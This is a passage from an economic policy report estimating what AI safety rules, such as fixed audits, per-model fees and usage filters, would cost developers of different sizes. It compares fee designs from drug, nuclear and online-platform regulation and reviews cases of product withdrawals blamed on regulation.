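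In negotiations over the next version of the fees, the FDA said that the tiers encouraged companies to transfer ownership of drugs to avoid fees, though it accepted that some transfers had legitimate business reasons. It also said that small companies faced a heavy cost per approval and were more likely to fall behind on payments. FDA's *Generic Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows 259 companies in the smallest tier, but the agency expected only 221 to pay, 15% fewer, after allowing for unpaid fees, closures, withdrawn drugs and moves between tiers. The reduction in the largest tier was 8%. Even before the new fee began, the agency expected it to make some companies give up approvals, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic User Fee Hikes Could Disrupt US FDA Drug Pricing Campaign*.

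The FDA therefore proposed replacing the tiers with a fee for each approval, up to a maximum per company (Lachman Consultants, *Could Seismic Changes Come to GDUFA IV Fees*, 2026). If the fee were $20,000 and the maximum applied at 100 approvals, a company with one approval would pay $20,000 and one with 500 would pay $2 million. The current programme runs until the end of September 2027, and Congress has to renew it. Eglovitch's *GDUFA IV* (2026) covers the negotiations.

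Lawmakers could run into the same problems if they charged AI developers by the number of models each one offers. A developer near a threshold could withdraw an old model or move it to another company, even if customers still wanted it.

### Reactors, online platforms and AI

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges each large American power reactor the same yearly fee, roughly $5 million. At that fee, a reactor a tenth of the size would pay ten times as much for each unit of power. In 2016 the commission adopted a sliding scale for small modular reactors, which companies can install in groups. A site with up to 250 megawatts of thermal power would pay a minimum fee, which would rise with each additional megawatt to the full amount at 2,000 megawatts. The gradual increase avoids the FDA's steps, and a company can't easily disguise a reactor's power. But no company was running a small modular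 reactor commercially in the United States at the time, so there was no evidence of the scale's effect on entry.

The EU's Digital Services Act charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. Each company's share depends on its number of users, but it can't exceed 0.05% of the company's worldwide yearly profit. A company with a profit of €20 billion therefore pays at most €10 million, and one that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta complained that profitable companies had to cover the share of unprofitable ones.

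Meta and TikTok challenged the fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The court ruled that the Commission should have set out its method of counting users in a general rule, as the law required, rather than in decisions addressed to individual companies. It let the fees stand temporarily while the Commission corrected this. The case gives AI lawmakers a reason to define the measure used to set fees in the law itself, especially if it is as easy to dispute as the number of users.

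A profit limit would work badly for AI, because a frontier developer that spends more on training than it earns would pay nothing. The Illinois law leaves open how to divide its charge on large AI developers. Charging 0.01% of revenue above $500 million would avoid a sudden jump at that threshold. A developer with revenue of $501 million would pay $100, and one with $50 billion would pay $4.95 million. This would be a fair way to fund a regulator, but it wouldn't reflect the risk of theft, which can be just as high at the smaller company.

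### Who pays for the audit

Lawmakers can also change who pays for compliance work, or how often a developer has to repeat it. Suppose a startup has $10 million in revenue, a large developer has $10 billion, and three jurisdictions each require a $600,000 audit.

| Arrangement | Startup pays | Large developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| A separate audit for each jurisdiction | $1.8 million (18% of revenue) | $1.8 million (0.018%) |
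| One audit that all three accept | $600,000 (6%) | $600,000 (0.006%) |
| One audit, with an 80% subsidy for the startup | $120,000 (1.2%) | $600,000 (0.006%) |
| One audit each, paid from a fund that charges by revenue | $1,200 (0.012%) | $1.2 million (0.012%) |
| Free testing by a government agency | Staff time only | Staff time only |

Accepting one audit in several jurisdictions saves both developers the same amount, which matters far more to the startup. The jurisdictions could use part of the saving to require a better audit. A $900,000 audit would still cost half as much as three separate ones. But if each jurisdiction accepts any auditor that another has approved, developers will look for the most lenient one, so the jurisdictions need a common minimum standard. A mistake by the one auditor would also go uncorrected in all three places. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to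 an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so jurisdictions that are slow to recognize an audit could approve an out-of-date result.

A subsidy for small developers targets help more closely, but it doesn't change the auditor's incentives. The startup still chooses the auditor and may prefer one that finds nothing wrong. It also has less reason to resist a high price, since it pays only $20,000 of each extra $100,000. If the harm comes from each model's existence, the subsidy also encourages developers to release more models that carry the risk.

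A common fund does more for audit quality, because auditors have less reason to please the companies they examine if the fund chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on those companies, along with rules against shopping for a favourable auditor and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the companies being audited. A fund that charges by revenue would also cost the startup almost nothing. Large developers would pay more, and they might object to paying for audits of their competitors.

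Public testing removes the commercial conflict entirely. Bullock describes a 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test the hacking abilities of frontier models before release. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent half of the $100 million a year in the draft federal bill on testing, at $1 million per model, it could test 50 models a year. If more models needed testing, some developers would have to wait, and the delay could harm a startup more than a testing fee would. The quality of the tests would also depend on politics. Bullock argues that the government can't build the necessary expertise in days or months, and notes that the commerce secretary has generally been sceptical about AI safety.

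Licensing private verifiers could make their work more reliable. Under the draft bill, the agency would set minimum requirements for audits, write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of bad verifiers. Bullock expects this to stop verifiers from competing to be lenient, as he predicts they will in Illinois. But he found that the draft didn't clearly require a developer to fix the problems a verifier reported. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

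Licensing verifiers doesn't reduce what a small developer pays, and it may increase it. A licence is a fixed cost for the verifier. If keeping one costs $2 million a year, a verifier with 40 clients has to charge each of them $50,000 more, and one with four clients has to charge $500,000 more. Few companies develop frontier models, so a verifier may have closer to four clients than 40. Fixed costs could then concentrate the market for verifiers, as they could the market for AI.

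### Letting AI do the compliance work

AI may eventually do much of this work itself, which O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) call *automated compliance*. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, they expect future systems to run evaluations, report the results, watch for incidents and notify regulators, all at low cost. O'Keefe generally favours more regulation of AI and Frazier less, but they agree that cheaper compliance would ease the tradeoff between safety and innovation.

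One proposal is an *automatability trigger*, a clause that brings a rule into force only when AI has reduced the cost of compliance below a set level. This would let lawmakers pass a rule early without imposing its full cost on startups. The trigger should help small developers most when the cost of compliance is fixed. Large developers may benefit first, though, because they can use their most capable models for compliance before releasing them.

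Some costs will remain. O'Keefe and Frazier expect these to be larger than the legal scholar Paul Ohm does, who argues that automation will bring compliance costs close to zero. Writing a report is easy to automate, but a developer still has to buy the computing for its tests and lose sales while it waits for the results. Suppose a duty costs $1 million a year, $200,000 of that can't be automated, and the rest halves each year. The cost after *t* years is

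$200,000 + $800,000 × (1/2)^*t*

The rule takes effect after three years if the trigger is $300,000, but never does if the trigger is $100,000. Developers that wanted to delay the rule would have a reason to report high costs, so the law would need an independent measure of those costs.

The value of waiting depends on the harm. In this example, a three-year wait saves each developer $2 million. It exposes the public to $30 million more in expected harm from each model if the delayed duty is the audit that prevents $10 million of expected theft and loss of control a year, but only $150,000 if the duty prevents $50,000 of bad advice a year. A trigger therefore suits paperwork and minor harms better than the dangers that justify a fixed cost.

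Automation could improve audits by letting an auditor run many more tests and repeat them after each update. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that properly using a compliance system could count as evidence that a developer had followed the law, and that regulators should automate some of their own checking too. But if a developer tests a model with another version of the same model, both may miss the same problems. If a regulator accepted the result without an independent check, compliance would be cheaper but the audit would be less informative.

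## Which developers are most exposed: estimates and recorded withdrawals

A yearly audit of every model would barely affect a frontier lab's finances but would put a small startup that adapts other companies' models out of business. A filter that added 20% to serving costs would do the most harm to a mid-sized developer with thin margins. These estimates apply the break-even formula to five developers, three based on published accounts and two invented.

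### The five developers

The frontier lab has Anthropic's finances. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts its adjusted margin at 15%. That margin excludes share-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

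The cost of serving Anthropic's customers is harder to establish. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the financial data firm PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%. That now looks low, because it implies costs of $6.5 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts all of Anthropic's computing costs that quarter, including research, at $5.6 billion. The estimates below assume that serving customers takes 40% of revenue and that Anthropic has 12 models on sale, though 12 is probably too high.

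The diversified company resembles Microsoft. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) compares Microsoft's revenue of $281.7 billion in the 2025 financial year with its AI business of about $13 billion. In this example, the AI business has 15 models and an assumed profit margin of 10%.

The mid-sized company is MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* shows revenue of $116.6 million and gross profit of $20.8 million. *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*, by 卜, reports that the company spent $297 million on research and made an adjusted loss of $293 million. The estimates double these half-year figures, treat all cost of sales as serving cost and assume six models.

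The open-weight developer and the startup are invented. The open-weight developer has $5 million of revenue from hosting and depends on donors. Some real ones are better funded. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a €3 billion funding round in 2026.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Serving cost | Profit before any rule | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | $67.8 billion | $27.1 billion (assumed) | $10.2 billion, adjusted | 12 (assumed) |
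| Diversified company's AI business | $13 billion | $5.2 billion (assumed) | $1.3 billion (assumed) | 15 (assumed) |
| Mid-sized company | $233 million | $192 million | −$586 million, adjusted | 6 (assumed) |
| Open-weight developer (all assumed) | $5 million | $3 million | −$18 million | 3 |
| Startup adapting others' models (all assumed) | $3 million | $1.5 million | $200,000 | 5 |

### What three kinds of rule would cost them

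The light fixed regime costs $300,000 a year per company, slightly more than Rinehart's highest estimate for New York's paperwork, plus $50,000 per model. The heavy regime costs $3 million a year per company for security and compliance staff, plus $2 million a year per model, split about evenly between a level 2 audit and the developer's own tests and documents. Under the third regime, a filter adds either 1% or 20% to serving costs, close to Anthropic's figures for 2026 and 2025 respectively.

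The heavy regime of audits would cost the frontier lab $27 million a year, and the 1% filter would cost it $271 million, ten times as much. The startup would pay $15,000 for the filter and $13 million for the audits, almost 900 times as much.

The next table shows the revenue each developer would need to break even if prices and other costs stayed the same.

| Developer | Revenue now | No rule | Light fixed | Heavy fixed | 1% filter | 20% filter |
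|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | $67.8 billion | $50.9 billion | $50.9 billion | $50.9 billion | $51.2 billion | $58.7 billion |
| Diversified company's AI business | $13 billion | $10.8 billion | $10.8 billion | $10.9 billion | $10.9 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Mid-sized company | $233 million | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.7 billion | $44 billion |
| Open-weight developer | $5 million | $50 million | $51 million | $73 million | $51 million | $71 million |
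| Startup | $3 million | $2.6 million | $3.7 million | $28.6 million | $2.6 million | $3.3 million |

The frontier lab stays profitable in every case, and this doesn't depend much on the assumed serving cost. Even if all of Anthropic's third-quarter computing had gone to customers, a 20% filter would have taken 11.6% of revenue, less than the 15% adjusted margin. Nolan reports that price cuts alone reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 22 times the yearly cost of the heavy regime.

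Enforcing its own terms could cost Anthropic more than audits would. The investor research firm Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A rule that made Anthropic find and remove all such customers would cost it that revenue, less the cost of serving them.

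The diversified company could pay to comply with any of these rules from its other businesses, so a fine is the larger risk. The AI Act allows fines on model developers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $8.5 billion for a company of Microsoft's size, or 65% of its AI revenue. Nagrath objects to counting revenue from unrelated businesses toward the limit. A fine near the maximum is unlikely, because fines have to be proportionate.

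### Why a mid-sized developer fears the filter

MiniMax keeps about 18 cents of each dollar of sales after serving costs. A filter that added 20% to serving costs would take 16 of those cents, so the company would need twelve times as much revenue to cover its other costs. If the filter added 22%, MiniMax would lose money on every sale, and higher sales could not make it profitable. The heavy fixed regime would raise its break-even revenue by only 2%, because its research budget is much larger than the cost of the audits.

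MiniMax could recover the cost of the filter by raising prices about 16% if its competitors also had to run one. Recovering the cost would be harder if they had cheaper filters or sold in places without the rule.

Zhipu, another listed Chinese developer, has become more exposed to per-use costs. In the first half of 2025, it earned 15.2% of its revenue from cloud services and most of the rest from models that customers ran on their own servers. A year later, the cloud share was 86.5%, according to 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026). Its gross margin fell from 50% to 26.4%, which 虎嗅's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026) attributes mainly to this shift. Customers who run the models themselves would also have to run any required filter, but Zhipu now handles most of the use, so it would bear most of that cost. A filter that raised its cost of revenue by 20% would cut its gross margin to about 12%.

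### Who pays easily and who doesn't

| Developer | Full duties under current state laws | Result if every rule applied | The result depends most on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Covered | Pays easily for fixed duties and the 1% filter; the 20% filter takes about half its adjusted profit | Leaving share-based pay out of costs |
| Diversified company | Covered if it has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Pays easily; the 20% filter takes 80% of the AI business's profit | The assumed 10% margin |
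| Mid-sized company | Exempt below $500 million in revenue | Already unprofitable; the 20% filter nearly wipes out its gross margin | Whether competitors raise prices too |
| Open-weight developer | Exempt | The heavy regime raises its yearly deficit from $18 million to $27 million | Donors' willingness to pay more |
| Startup | Exempt | Unprofitable under both fixed regimes and the 20% filter | Its small profit, and the law counting adapted models as new |

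Under the 20% filter, the startup would lose $100,000, which a 3.3% price rise would cover if no customers left. Under the heavy regime, it would need to raise prices more than fivefold. Even if the law didn't count adapted models as new ones, the heavy regime would cost the startup $3 million, all of its revenue.

With $60 million in the bank, the open-weight developer could run for 40 months without a rule and about 27 months under the heavy regime. The filter estimates cover only the developer's hosting service, since it can't filter downloaded copies of its model.

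Exemptions therefore protect the developers that fixed compliance costs would hurt most, though a growing company can lose its exemption. 北京商报 reports that MiniMax's annualised revenue passed $800 million in August 2026. If sales continued at that rate through 2027 and the company had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it could face California's full duties in 2028. The EU's rules have no revenue test, so they could apply to MiniMax sooner.

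Company accounts can't confirm these estimates, because they rarely show compliance spending. Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* explains that companies don't have to report compliance costs separately if the amounts are immaterial, so the costs can end up under research or administration.

### Compliance compared with training

The rival explanation for the small number of frontier developers is that training costs too much, and the figures below support it. An unsigned and weakly sourced *Private Company Research Note* puts Anthropic's training spending at $4.1 billion in 2025. The heavy regime would add 0.7% to that. If the true spending were a tenth of that figure, the regime would still add less than 7%.

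| Developer | Yearly cost of the heavy regime | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | $27 million | 0.7% of estimated 2025 training spending |
| Mid-sized company | $15 million | 2.5% of yearly research spending |
| Open-weight developer | $9 million | 45% of its assumed $20 million budget |
| Startup | $13 million | 52 times its training cost, at an assumed $50,000 per model |

The cost of training is also rising. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites research finding that training a frontier model becomes 2 to 3.5 times as expensive each year. Even a doubling from $4.1 billion would add 150 times the cost of the heavy regime in one year. A developer that can't raise the money for training won't reach the stage where it has to pay for an audit.

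The number of developers training models with large amounts of compute grew as the first rules arrived, although it might have grown faster without them. The Future Society estimated in 2023, before any of the frontier laws took effect, that only six companies had trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP. By September 2026, 12 developers had probably passed the higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an Epoch AI count cited by Nagrath.

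Only one of the 12 companies is European. Regulation may be part of the reason, but European developers also have less money. Mistral's €3 billion round was about a twentieth of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026. Twelve companies are too few to separate the effect of regulation from that of funding.

An expensive filter is the exception. At 20% of serving cost, it would cost the frontier lab $5.4 billion a year, more than the estimated training bill for 2025. A developer could respond by training smaller models or releasing fewer. Training costs explain why few companies reach the frontier, but they don't explain the risk to fine-tuners, which spend very little on training.

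### Withdrawals, delays and closures

Companies have cited regulation when closing AI products, leaving countries or delaying releases, but most of the best-known cases involve laws other than AI safety rules.

| Case | What happened | Kind of law | Evidence for the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | Blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks | Privacy | Regulator's order |
| Google in the EU, 2023 | Released its Bard chatbot almost four months later than in the US | Privacy | Irish regulator said it lacked information from Google |
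| Meta in the EU, 2024 | Withheld Llama models that process images | Privacy | Company's statement |
| Apple in the EU, 2024 | Delayed its AI features for iPhones | Competition | Company's statement |
| Ross Intelligence, 2021 | Closed | Copyright | Company's statement; the lawsuit is on record |
| Woebot, 2025 | Closed its therapy chatbot | Medical devices | Founder's statement |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Withdrew two models worldwide | Export control | Government order |

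OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after the country's privacy regulator objected to how the company used personal data and to its lack of age checks. It restored the service once it had added privacy notices and controls, a fairly small amount of compliance work.

Meta blamed an unpredictable European regulatory environment when it withheld its models. Axios reported at the time that Meta's concern was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not the AI Act. Apple said that the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, could force it to weaken the security of its products. It released the delayed features on European iPhones in spring 2025 with the law still in force, which suggests that the law made the release harder but not impossible. Both companies were arguing with European regulators and had a reason to blame the rules for a delay.

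Ross Intelligence, which made a legal research tool, said a copyright lawsuit from the publisher Thomson Reuters had left it unable to raise money. Defending such a suit costs a small company about as much as a large one, so it affects a company's survival much as a fixed compliance cost does. Woebot comes closest to being a product that a safety rule closed. Its founder told the health news site STAT that the main reasons were the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the FDA, which regulates medical devices. A developer has to pay that fixed cost before the product earns much, but it applies to medical claims rather than to a model's general abilities.

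The evidence is strongest for the Anthropic case, because the government ordered it. The export-control order covered foreign nationals even if they lived in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. If Anthropic had already had a system for checking nationality, it might have been able to keep serving Americans.

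Companies also hold models back by choice. Sacra reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, but with different safeguards and access limited to trusted programmes. That limit is the company's own safety decision rather than a legal duty, so it does not count as a withdrawal caused by regulation.

A duty to evaluate, audit or filter a general-purpose model was not the deciding issue in any of the seven cases in the table. These cases provide little reassurance about the newer laws, because California's duties began only in January 2026 and state thresholds exempt the companies least able to pay. The table also covers only prominent cases, and it can't include founders who read the rules and never start a company, since they make no announcement.

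### What happened to PerceptIn

PerceptIn, an autonomous-driving startup founded in California in 2016, is often cited as a company that regulation destroyed. According to a commentary in Fortune, the company budgeted $10,000 for compliance, spent more than $344,000 on each deployment and went out of business in late 2025. The commentary uses the case to argue against US states having different AI laws.

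In the first-hand account in the Kennedy School Review, $10,000 was the budget for one project in a European city, which ended up costing $200,000, or 20 times as much as planned. The $344,000 figure is an average across deployments, so comparing it with that project's budget makes the final cost look like 34 times the budget.

| Place | What PerceptIn paid for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| China | Its own tests on simulated real-world scenarios, because no official standard existed | $300,000 a year |
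| European city | Risk plans for 40 scenarios, which took 400 working days instead of 20 | $200,000 |
| Japan | More than two years of preparation and publicity to win officials' confidence | $500,000 |

These examples don't include American state laws. In China the problem was a lack of rules, so PerceptIn had to invent its own test plan. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, an earlier version of the account, described that work in January 2023, almost three years before the reported closure. Compliance costs may have weakened the company, but the commentary gives no evidence that they caused it to close, and it doesn't rule out weak demand or a lack of investors.

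PerceptIn's experience shows how a small company can underestimate the work a new regulatory duty requires. The European project cost $500 per working day, as budgeted, but took 20 times as many days as PerceptIn expected. Engineers also had to stop developing the product to answer regulators' questions. An AI developer writing its first safety case could underestimate the work in the same way.

In other ways PerceptIn is a poor guide to model developers. *Critical Business Decision Making for Technology Startups* (Liu 2020) gives its target price as under $70,000 per vehicle, so compliance for an average deployment cost about as much as five vehicles. PerceptIn also had to pay compliance costs again in each new city, whereas a developer can often serve many cities with one audited model. Wu and Liu (2021) note in *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* that software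 companies can often fix compliance problems with updates after release, while an autonomous-driving startup needs approvals from the first day. A law requiring an audit before release would put a model developer closer to PerceptIn's position.

### A simulation that depends on its starting point

The Kennedy School Review account also simulates a startup with a 13% operating margin. Part of its compliance cost is fixed, and the rest is 5% of revenue. When the fixed part triples, the startup's margin falls to −7%, while a technology giant's margin barely changes.

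The fall of 20 percentage points has to equal the increase in the fixed cost, which is twice its original size. The startup must therefore have been spending 10% of its revenue on fixed compliance costs to begin with. If *f* is that starting share, then

new margin = 13% − 2 × *f*

| Fixed compliance cost at the start | Margin after it triples |
|---|---|
| 10% of revenue | −7% |
| 6.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 11% |
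| 0.04%, the frontier lab's share under the heavy regime | 12.9% |

The −7% follows entirely from the assumed 10%, so the simulation shows the effect of a large fixed cost but is not evidence that startups have one. The commentary in Fortune presents the simulation as an analysis by Harvard researchers showing that regulation uses up startups' money faster than they can earn it. PerceptIn's cost of $344,000 is about 10% of the sales from a deployment of 50 vehicles, so the assumption is plausible for a company like it. For a model developer, the cost could be anywhere from a fraction of a percent of its revenue to several times its revenue.

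The simulation never triples the part of the cost that grows with revenue. Tripling it would raise it from 5% to 15% of revenue and cut the margin from 13% to 3%, for a startup or a large company with the same starting margin.
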